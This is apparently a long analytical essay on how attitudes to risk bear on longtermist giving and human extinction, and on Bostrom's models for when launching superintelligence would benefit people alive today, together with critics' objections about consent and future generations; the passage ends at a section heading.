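The function r describes her attitude to risk. It rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25, so she is averse to risk.

Suppose a long future for humanity has a 60% chance of being happy, with a utility of 100, and a 40% chance of being miserable, with a utility of −100. Extinction has a utility of 0. The expected utility of survival is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20, so an expected-utility maximiser prefers survival. Someone with r(p) = p² multiplies the possible gain of 200 over the miserable future by 0.6², so she values survival at −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28 and prefers extinction. She would prefer survival only if the chance of the happy future were above about 71%.

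Diminishing utility can lead to the same preference. If the happy future is worth only 50, the expected utility of survival is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−100) = −10. But someone who assigns these utilities believes that the miserable future is twice as bad as the happy one is good, and we can ask her to defend that belief. Someone who weights risk can refuse the gamble even if she thinks the happy future is exactly as good as the miserable one is bad.

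### Pettigrew's argument

Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve the lives people lead in it. Many argue that work on these goals has the highest expected value. Pettigrew accepts their view of which outcomes are good and objects only to the inference that we should maximise expected value.

His model has four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life filled with extraordinary pleasure.

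| Future | Utility | Present probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable: as many people for as long, in constant suffering | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount by working towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either way, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion.

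Giving to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units, whereas saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life. But if the donor's risk function is r(p) = p¹·⁵, giving to the Happy Future Fund lowers risk-weighted expected utility by about 9 million units, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount. A donor with this risk function is moderately risk-averse and, in Sheila's position, would accept 35 species for certain in place of a 50% chance of 100.

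The change comes mostly from how little weight she gives to the best outcome. The long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but she gives it a weight of only about 3 in 100 million, roughly 300 times smaller. The long miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and she gives it a weight only 50% larger, 1.5 in 10 million.

Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to support a Quiet End Foundation. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject longtermists' view of value, or their view that only consequences matter, but he says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw. He hopes the paper will make people think harder about risk without changing where they donate. To answer his argument, longtermists need either a reason to reject risk weighting or a different account of the possible futures.

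### Are miserable futures likely enough?

The next table shows how likely the long miserable future must be before a donor with these utilities should hasten extinction. It keeps Pettigrew's other numbers and uses risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ. The last row is close to the most risk-averse attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. According to Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, someone with that attitude treats a 50% chance as if it were about one in six.

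| k | Species for certain worth a 50% chance of 100 | Chance of misery above which extinction is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 4 in 100 million |
| 2 | 25 | 1 in 100 million |
| 2.58 | 17 | 1 in 100 million |

The assumed chance of misery is 10 in 100 million, so all three risk-averse donors prefer extinction. If that chance were a thousand times smaller, none of them would. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of a thousand, so we can't use the model to determine which charity a risk-averse person should support.

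The middling future matters even more, because it is by far the most likely. Pettigrew gives it the value of a decade of extraordinary pleasure for ten billion people, though it may last a billion years. If it were worth two centuries of such pleasure instead, all the donors in the table would want to reduce the risk of extinction. Even then, if it lasted a billion years with the same population, an average year of life in it would be worth less than a millionth of a year in the happy future. Someone who thinks suffering would cancel out nearly all the happiness in a middling future would need a reason to expect such a close balance.

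Someone who thinks the long miserable future is more likely than 1 in 10 million has to think middling futures are correspondingly better if she wants humanity to survive. If she puts the chance of the miserable future at 1%, a middling future must be worth about 1% as much as the happy one. That seems a modest requirement for anyone who thinks most people's lives are well worth living, but it is harder to meet for someone who also counts the welfare of other animals. Pettigrew points out that while human lives have improved over the past few centuries, farmers have kept far more livestock in far worse conditions. People might treat artificial minds just as badly.

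Pettigrew also considers whether art and science, or the existence of humanity itself, might have value beyond the pleasure they bring. If art and science made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, the donor with k = 1.5 would favour survival again. A donor with k = 1.6 would still favour extinction even if they made that future eight times as good. Valuing humanity's existence for its own sake could also reverse the result, because it would raise the value of the miserable future too. Pettigrew objects that we value people for what they might do, and in the miserable future they never do it. Someone who agrees with Frick that humanity is worth sustaining for its own sake can reject that explanation.

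Even a donor who is mainly worried about misery has better options than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. If two projects reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, but one replaces it with extinction and the other with a happy or middling future, everyone should prefer the second, whatever their attitude to risk.

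People are also unlikely to be able to end humanity peacefully. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that voluntary extinction would need everyone to comply and nobody to conceive by accident. More realistic ways to hasten extinction involve wrecking the climate, building worse weapons or rushing the development of dangerous AI. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that these would also make a miserable future more likely if people survived. This is a convincing practical objection to hastening extinction, but longtermists still face a challenge, because a risk-averse donor may have reason not to fund work that only prevents extinction.

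### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse. Pettigrew uses an example about eight hikers roped together to extend it to everyone. Their leader reaches a dangerous stretch and must decide, without consulting the others, whether to go on. If she falls, they all fall. All eight agree about how likely a fall is and how bad it would be, but three would rather turn back and five would rather continue. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when our choice could harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

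Buchak's own, stricter principle is that unless we know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for him as if he had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since it would apply even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person was so cautious. He would instead average the risk functions of everyone affected, giving more weight to the cautious ones. Experiments suggest that most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be similar. If so, even a donor who is indifferent to risk may have to choose for them as if she were averse to it.

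Kowalczyk and Venkatesh instead say that the hikers' leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also fits cases where the proposed principle gives odd results. For example, a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how the patient feels about risk in general.

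Mogensen objects that averaging people's risk functions still doesn't respect their attitudes to risk. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have Allais's preferences and get the same benefit from money. Someone must choose between two policies for them, and each policy's result depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
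| Policy E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Policy F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Both prefer F, which guarantees Afryea $1 million and gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But on every ticket the two policies pay the same amounts, only to different people. Anyone who applies a shared risk function to the total benefit must therefore be indifferent between the policies, even though both people affected prefer F.

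Mogensen reports Pettigrew's reply that we owe other people a justification only for the risk function we use, not for the resulting choice. This restriction seems strange. If Afryea and Beom-seok ask why someone chose E, she can hardly answer that she used their own attitude to risk, because every other attitude would also have permitted E.

One could instead work out how good each policy is for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, and add up the results. But this is impossible for most future people. Mogensen argues that a gamble has no risk-weighted value for someone who exists in only some of its outcomes, because she has no level of welfare in the others. He tries assessing each possible population separately and then combining the results, but in one example, adding a person with a good life to one outcome lowers the gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56.

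Our choices also affect what attitudes future people have. In a case from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a woman can have a child in her twenties who might be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would certainly be satisfied and would grow up to love risk. By the cautious child's attitude to risk, she should have waited, and by the other child's, she should have taken the gamble. Either choice therefore goes against the attitude of the child she has, even though having the satisfied child harms no one. These objections seem strong enough to defeat the claim that everyone must adopt a cautious attitude for the sake of future people, but they don't show that a person is wrong to be cautious herself.

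### Risk in the outcome and in one's own contribution

Many donors who call themselves risk-averse would rather fight poverty than reduce existential risk, because they want to be confident of achieving something. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that these donors are averse to risk in the difference they make themselves, which differs from being averse to risk in how the world turns out.

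In an example from the Worldview Investigations Team (WIT) at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, a donor chooses between a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of helping people through a malaria charity. A donor who is averse to making no difference may give to the malaria charity even if the other donation has a much higher expected value. Someone who worries about how badly the world might go may do the opposite. Suppose extinction is the worst that can happen and is worth 0, while survival is worth 100. Cutting the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% then adds 1 point of expected utility. If we allow for risk aversion with r(p) = p², which squares the probability of survival, the same cut is worth (0.96² − 0.95²) × 100, or about 1.9 points.

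WIT finds that aversion to the worst outcomes strengthens the case for reducing existential risk. Pettigrew gets the opposite result because his model includes a future far worse than extinction. People who are averse to risk in the outcome therefore won't agree about extinction until they agree about how likely and how bad such futures are.

Being averse to risk in one's own contribution has a more basic problem. WIT works through a simple case from Greaves and colleagues in which a coin toss determines both how good the world already is and what one of two acts achieves. The version below adds numbers.

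| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Act A adds | 10 | 10 |
| Act B adds | 0 | 22 |
| World after act A | 20 | 10 |
| World after act B | 10 | 22 |

Act A is certain to add 10, while B has a 50% chance of adding 22 and a 50% chance of adding nothing. A donor who applies r(p) = p² to her own contribution values B at 0.25 × 22 = 5.5, so she chooses A. But the world is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20 if she chooses A, and 10 or 22 if she chooses B. B stochastically dominates A, so nobody who cares only about how good the world is should choose A.

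When there are many such donors, their choices can also work against their own aims. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save 10 lives for certain or take an independent 50% chance of saving 22. If they all choose the certain option, they save 10,000 lives. If they all take the gamble, they save about 11,000 on average, and the probability that they save fewer than 10,000 is about 0.2%.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that these preferences can't come from pure benevolence, but they don't call them immoral. WIT partly defends the preferences on the grounds that people usually know more about what their donation will do than about how much good the whole world contains, so looking at the difference they make may be a sensible shortcut. It also suggests that making a difference might matter in itself. The shortcut is justified only where it leads to good results, however, and the value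 of making a difference would be a poor reason to let more people die. Snowden (2015) goes further than Greaves and colleagues, arguing that risk aversion is unjustified whenever a person's aims are altruistic, so someone making a single donation should give it all to one charity. But his conclusion also rules out caution about how the whole world turns out, which is harder to dismiss as self-regarding.

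### Changing one's mind after bad news

The main difficulty for a risk-averse person is that her plans may change in ways she already regrets. In the earlier case, a happy future is worth 100, a miserable one −100 and extinction 0, with r(p) = p². Suppose a reliable study is about to reveal which of two equally likely situations humanity is in. Either a happy future is already certain, or humanity faces the gamble with a 60% chance of happiness and a 40% chance of misery.

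| Plan | Happy | Extinct | Miserable | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive whatever the study finds | 80% | 0% | 20% | 28 |
| Choose extinction after bad news | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25 |

Before the study, she prefers the first plan. But if the news is bad, she values survival at −28 and chooses extinction. She can foresee this, so she would give up as much as 3 units of utility to cancel the study, even if it is free. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to cancel it, because she would still value survival at 20 after the bad news.

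Buchak defends avoiding free information in some cases because it might be misleading, but this study is always right. The cautious person could resolve in advance to ignore the bad news. But Gustafsson's objection to resolutions applies here too, since the cautious person will still prefer extinction when the time comes. And if the study takes fifty years, other people will have to carry out the resolution, and they may see no reason to.

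Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a similar problem with waiting for new abilities. In their example, civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. A person with r(p) = p² values this gamble at −2 per planet, so she wants to end civilisation on both. Humanity can go extinct now, leaving civilisation on the other planet to continue, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it end civilisation there as well.

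If she waits, she has a 50% chance of getting 0, which she prefers to the gamble of acting now, and a 50% chance of facing that same gamble. Yet she values waiting at −15.5 and acting now at −2. The chance of ending both civilisations replaces some of the probability of utopia, and her formula reduces the weight of the best outcome more than that of the worst.

An expected-utility maximiser can say that survival gives humanity time to learn how good its future is likely to be, and to gain the means to improve it. A risk-weighter can't always count these as advantages. This seems a good reason not to use risk weighting for decisions about extinction, where an early mistake would end all learning. But this reason is no stronger than the general case for independence. Someone who thinks it reasonable to refuse Sheila's gamble may accept these results as a consequence of that view.

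Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) might narrow the disagreement, because anyone whose function r always rises with probability must prefer a stochastically dominant option, however averse to risk she is. Suppose the value of everything beyond humanity's control is independent of our fate and follows a distribution whose tails both fall off exponentially. In the 60–40 example, survival dominates extinction if the middle half of that distribution is at least about 340 units wide. In the four-future model, where happiness is a hundred times as likely as misery, reducing the risk of extinction dominates raising it if that width is at least about 30% of the value of the long happy future.

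On these assumptions, even a very cautious person should want humanity to survive. But if the curve were a normal curve, which has thinner tails, no width would be enough for dominance. And if she cares only about human lives, as the four-future model assumes, her background uncertainty is far too small for dominance, so she still has to decide how much caution is reasonable.

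## How much AI risk would be worth accepting for people alive today?

Nearly everyone alive today will be dead within about a century, whether or not humanity survives. Advanced AI might change that by curing ageing, or it might kill everybody much sooner. Someone who cares only about people who already exist can compare these possibilities in years of life, without deciding what the far future is worth.

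In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes that comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, in this case people alive today. He sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist later. In a note at the top of the forum version, he says he had planned to cover that view too but might never get to it.

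### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 / 0.0007).

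If launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be how good a year of life is before and after. Launching now raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

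x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Life expectancy after success | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

These are limits on the risk that everyone dies. An AI whose goals conflict with ours might leave some people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of building one could be higher, perhaps 100%. But failure could also be worse than death, and the formula leaves that out. If there is a 20% chance that people live for 1,400 years in misery, with each year as bad as a good year is good, the highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97% to 57%. It falls by 40 percentage points because the chance of misery takes up 20 points and another 20 points of success are needed to offset it.

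### Russian roulette or surgery?

In 2023 Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy wrote that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison. A patient with severe heart disease may die in surgery, but without it she has only months to live, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, as about 170,000 people already do every day.

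He is right that a person who refuses Russian roulette has a safe alternative, and that nobody alive today has one. But the surgery comparison fits each person much better than it fits humanity. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive may die, but their children and grandchildren will carry on, whereas nobody will if the launch goes wrong. So the comparison works only for someone who already accepts the person-affecting view.

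### How long should people wait for safer AI?

A heart patient might put off surgery because a better surgeon is on the way. In Bostrom's next model, people can delay the launch while research makes it safer. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r is the continuous rate of decline. If people launch after t years, their life expectancy is

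E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and launch at once if it is already lower.

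Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch by about 5 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch. That is a loss of about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and a launch would have been more likely to save the people who die waiting. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk reaches about 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

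The next table gives Bostrom's waiting times for several starting risks, along with the launch risk that the formula implies.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
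| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The case for launching early is stronger when progress in reducing the risk is either very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still fast enough to make a difference.

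Bostrom overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 years left to live, which means 2.5% of people die each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion. If the death rate stayed at 0.8% and research cut the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 6%, instead of 19%. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best level of risk at which to launch is probably between 6% and 19%.

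### Discounting and diminishing utility

The 97% limit also assumes that a year of life in the distant future matters as much to a person as next year does. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3%, which gives each year about 3% less weight than the one before. This rate reflects only impatience, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying first. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success therefore less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, instead of multiplying it by 35.

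The table below adds Bostrom's assumptions one at a time. The waiting times are his, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if waiting never makes AI safer | Wait if a 50% risk falls 10% a year | Wait if a 50% risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years | none |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
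| Also, life is twice as good after success | 72% | 6.7 years | none |
| Also, extra years have diminishing utility | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

A better life after a successful launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point, because it makes dying from a failed launch a greater loss as well as dying before the launch. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate should wait until the risk of a fatal launch was down to about 34%, if that risk fell by a tenth each year. When life after success is good enough, impatience favours launching earlier, because an impatient person wants that life sooner.

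In the last row, a person with x discounted, quality-adjusted years of life has a utility of x^0.74 / 0.74. This function has a curvature of 0.26, which is typical of health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. Someone with this curvature would risk immediate death to double her remaining life only if the chance of success were at least about 60%. Without discounting or any improvement in quality of life, the curvature lowers the 97% limit only to 93%.

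Those studies presumably asked about ordinary lifespans, so they are a weak guide to how much people would value their thousandth year. Many people would probably refuse a 10% chance of dying now for a 90% chance of 1,400 years. If they maximise expected utility, they must think 1,400 years is at most about 11% better than 40. That could be reasonable for someone whose main wish is to see her children grow up. People might also refuse because they are averse to risk itself, which Buchak's theory permits.

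### Why move fast and then pause?

In the scenarios so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. He also expects the easiest improvements to run out quickly. In the scenarios that reflect this, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for some weeks or months, 25% for about a year, 5% or 10% for several years, and 2% from then on.

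The earlier formula shows why this favours a short pause. Without discounting, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above about 2% while it is falling at 70% a year, or above 8% while it is falling at 25% a year. Once it is falling at only 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is still above 32%.

Suppose AGI arrives with a 20% risk, and the two fast stages last four months and a year. People should pause for those sixteen months, which lowers the risk to about 10%, and then launch. If the risk was falling by 5% a year before AGI existed, a sixteen-month delay then would have lowered it only from 20% to about 19%. So it can make sense to hurry towards AGI in order to reach the period when research achieves more, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI would arrive after five years by default, and for some starting risks the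 best plan is to hurry enough to launch after 1.3 years.

People can use tests to decide when to end the pause. Bostrom considers a decision-maker who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so her average estimate is 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. A single pass lowers her estimate to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. She does better by launching early after several passes and late after several failures than by fixing a date in advance.

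The case for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress, which is a guess about systems nobody has built, and on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that paused alone for sixteen months would lose its lead long before the pause ended. If it can't count on its rivals to pause too, hurrying brings the danger sooner without the pause that was supposed to justify it.

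He also warns that a pause can backfire. A government ban might exempt the military or push AI work into countries that are less careful, and hardware would keep improving, so progress might be dangerously sudden when the ban ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Slowing ageing without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would do them less harm than a ten-year wait does today. Critics in the online discussion of his paper complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. Bostrom agreed there that better longevity medicine, or better ways to preserve the bodies of the dead for later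 revival, would justify a longer delay. But he noted that longevity research has moved slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. That is a fair reason not to count on either, but someone who thinks ageing research has a reasonable chance of succeeding in the next 30 years should wait longer than the main model recommends.

### Growth against extinction

In Bostrom's basic model, all the gains come from longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, instead studies a planner who wants AI mainly for economic growth. The planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. Bostrom reports that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

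A simplified version shows how large this effect is. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that both growth and risk stop when the planner switches it off. She chooses the switch-off date that maximises the value of a year of life at that point, multiplied by the chance that people are still alive then. At the start, she values a year of life at six times a person's yearly consumption. This is roughly what you get by spreading a value of $10 million per life over 40 years, if people consume about $40,000 a year.

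If utility is logarithmic, each 10% rise in consumption adds about 0.1 to the value of a year of life, however rich people already are. That value starts at 6. Running the AI for another year adds about 0.1 to it, but the risk of extinction brings an expected loss of 1% of it. She therefore continues until the value reaches 10, which takes 40 years. By then people consume 55 times as much, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%.

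Each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the one before if the curvature is 2, and a quarter as much if it is 3.

| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Final consumption, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Curvature here applies to the value of consumption, while Bostrom's 0.26 applies to the value of additional years of life. As people get richer, they benefit less from another pay rise and have more to lose by dying. Jones used this idea in 2016 to argue that safety is a luxury good, so a rich enough society may do best to limit its own growth.

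According to Bostrom's summary, the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. A longer life adds whole years, each worth almost as much as the last, while wealth only improves the years people already have. In the simplified version with a curvature of 2, even unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so no single gamble with a risk above 1 − 6/7, or 14%, is worth taking for wealth alone. If AI also doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the limit would be 1 − (6 × 40) / (7 × 80), or 57%. With a 3% discount rate, it would be about 34%.

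People who already live comfortably have little reason to accept a large risk of extinction for faster growth. The case for accepting such a risk depends on superintelligence achieving medical advances that slower, safer research could not.

### Is a gamble with everyone's life like killing most people?

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, since both give each person a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. A reader objected that almost nobody would accept the second deal, which would kill about 7.8 billion people so that 240 million could live for centuries. Choosing the survivors by a fair lottery wouldn't make it decent. But those survivors could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations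 should think the gamble with everyone's life is worse than a deal they already find horrifying.

Bostrom replied in the online discussion that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that accepting a risk up to that level would raise life expectancy, and his later models add some of what it leaves out. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are equally good. Some egalitarians would also object that the lottery leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives, even though everyone had the same chance.

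The reader answered that the objection works at lower risks too. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic timing model is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%, which corresponds to killing about 2.5 billion people. Bostrom is right that people judge killing differently from running a risk, but the people who launched this system would know it had nearly a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, so they would be doing more than letting technology advance.

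The comparison is much less damaging when the risk is tiny. Governments approve vaccines that will kill a few people because the vaccines save many more. So the objection doesn't rule out every gamble, but it shows that adding up years of life leaves out something most people care about.

### Do people care only about those now alive?

Another critic in the discussion pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. A count of good years ignores these wishes, except where they affect how good someone's own life is.

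Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to hurry it for hers. He would use a separate, impersonal analysis for the wish that the world not end. He also said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one of several moral views that each have some influence in a "moral parliament".

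Concern for relatives may well cancel out when all of them are already alive. But the wish that humanity continue doesn't cancel out, because no opposite wish balances it. The people who have this wish are alive today, so someone who wants to give existing people what they want should count it, even if she gives no independent weight to future generations.

Existing people's concern for humanity's survival can make a large difference to how long they would wait before launching. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best launch time for existing people is then after nine years, which gives them a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 22 years, which would cut the risk from 32% to about 16%.

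In reply to a third critic, Bostrom argued that governments act more as though they want to benefit their present citizens than as though they count every possible future person equally. They spend far more on services for people alive now than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave large debts to later generations. The critic agreed but answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are no future people. This seems right, and it fits the surveys in which most people said that even painless human extinction would be bad.

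The narrower a person's concerns are, the more risk she should accept. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Damon Binder, 2021) has the worrying result that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. If such people control the launch of AGI, making AI safer may lead them to launch sooner.

### The old and the young

Even people who think only of themselves would choose different launch dates. Suppose an 80-year-old expects to live for another eight years, a death rate of 12.5% a year. If research cuts the risk of a launch by a tenth each year, then under the formula she should launch at any risk below about 54%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give her. If she doesn't discount the future or expect life to be much better afterwards, a short delay doesn't reduce her life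 expectancy, and she should wait as long as the risk is falling and she remains young.

Bostrom points out that people who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst-off, as prioritarians recommend, it should launch sooner than under his other models. The people with the fewest years left are also among the worst-off, so giving them priority favors an earlier launch too.

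Others think that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so a child has a stronger claim to her first 70 years than an old man has to more. On this view society should wait much longer. Bostrom answers that old age seems to have little to offer mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

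The study shows that old people value their lives, which is a good reply to anyone who says the old have lived long enough. It doesn't settle whether giving them a chance to live for centuries justifies exposing a five-year-old to a risk of death. If a launch killed everyone, the youngest children would have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who considers how people's lives turn out, and not only their prospects before the launch, should give that possibility special weight.

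The benefits may also be unequal. Suppose only one person in ten receives the treatments and the rest live as long as they would have anyway. Average life expectancy after success is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so launching raises the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would face that risk and gain no extra years.

### Who has agreed to the operation?

A surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, however good the odds are. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent to superintelligence. He doesn't insist that every person on Earth agree, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

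Häggström doubts that they would get it on anything like Bostrom's terms. If you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would think you were mad, and wouldn't name 95%, 20% or even 1%. Someone might reply that these people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls that paternalism, and he won't accept it when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies.

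He cites no survey, so this is only a plausible guess about public opinion. The discount rate and the curvature in Bostrom's models are meant to capture what people want, but the models give no weight to a person's refusal to gamble with everyone else's life. Someone might gladly take a risky drug for a chance of living 1,400 years and still vote against giving it to the whole world.

Häggström also complains that if anyone calls Bostrom's conclusions reckless, Bostrom can excuse himself by saying that they are only what follows from the person-affecting view. When others made a similar complaint in the online discussion, Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what a serious moral view implies without endorsing it, and that his own earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. That is a good defence of writing the paper but a weaker defence of its conclusion, where he calls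 surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that it is appropriate only for someone who ignores future generations.

A majority vote wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent. If most people voted to launch, those who voted against would face the same risk as everyone else, and if most voted to wait, some of the old and the sick would lose their only chance of a cure. These losses differ somewhat, because waiting leaves people with the illnesses they already have, while launching exposes people to a new risk of death without their consent.

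## How much AI risk would be worth accepting if future generations count?

The eight billion people who could vote on launching superintelligence are a tiny fraction of those who might ever live. On the impersonal view, those possible lives count too, so a failed launch would destroy far more value than the lives of everyone on Earth. But counting them also makes delay worse, because it would postpone all of a much larger future.

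### Twelve million years for one percentage point

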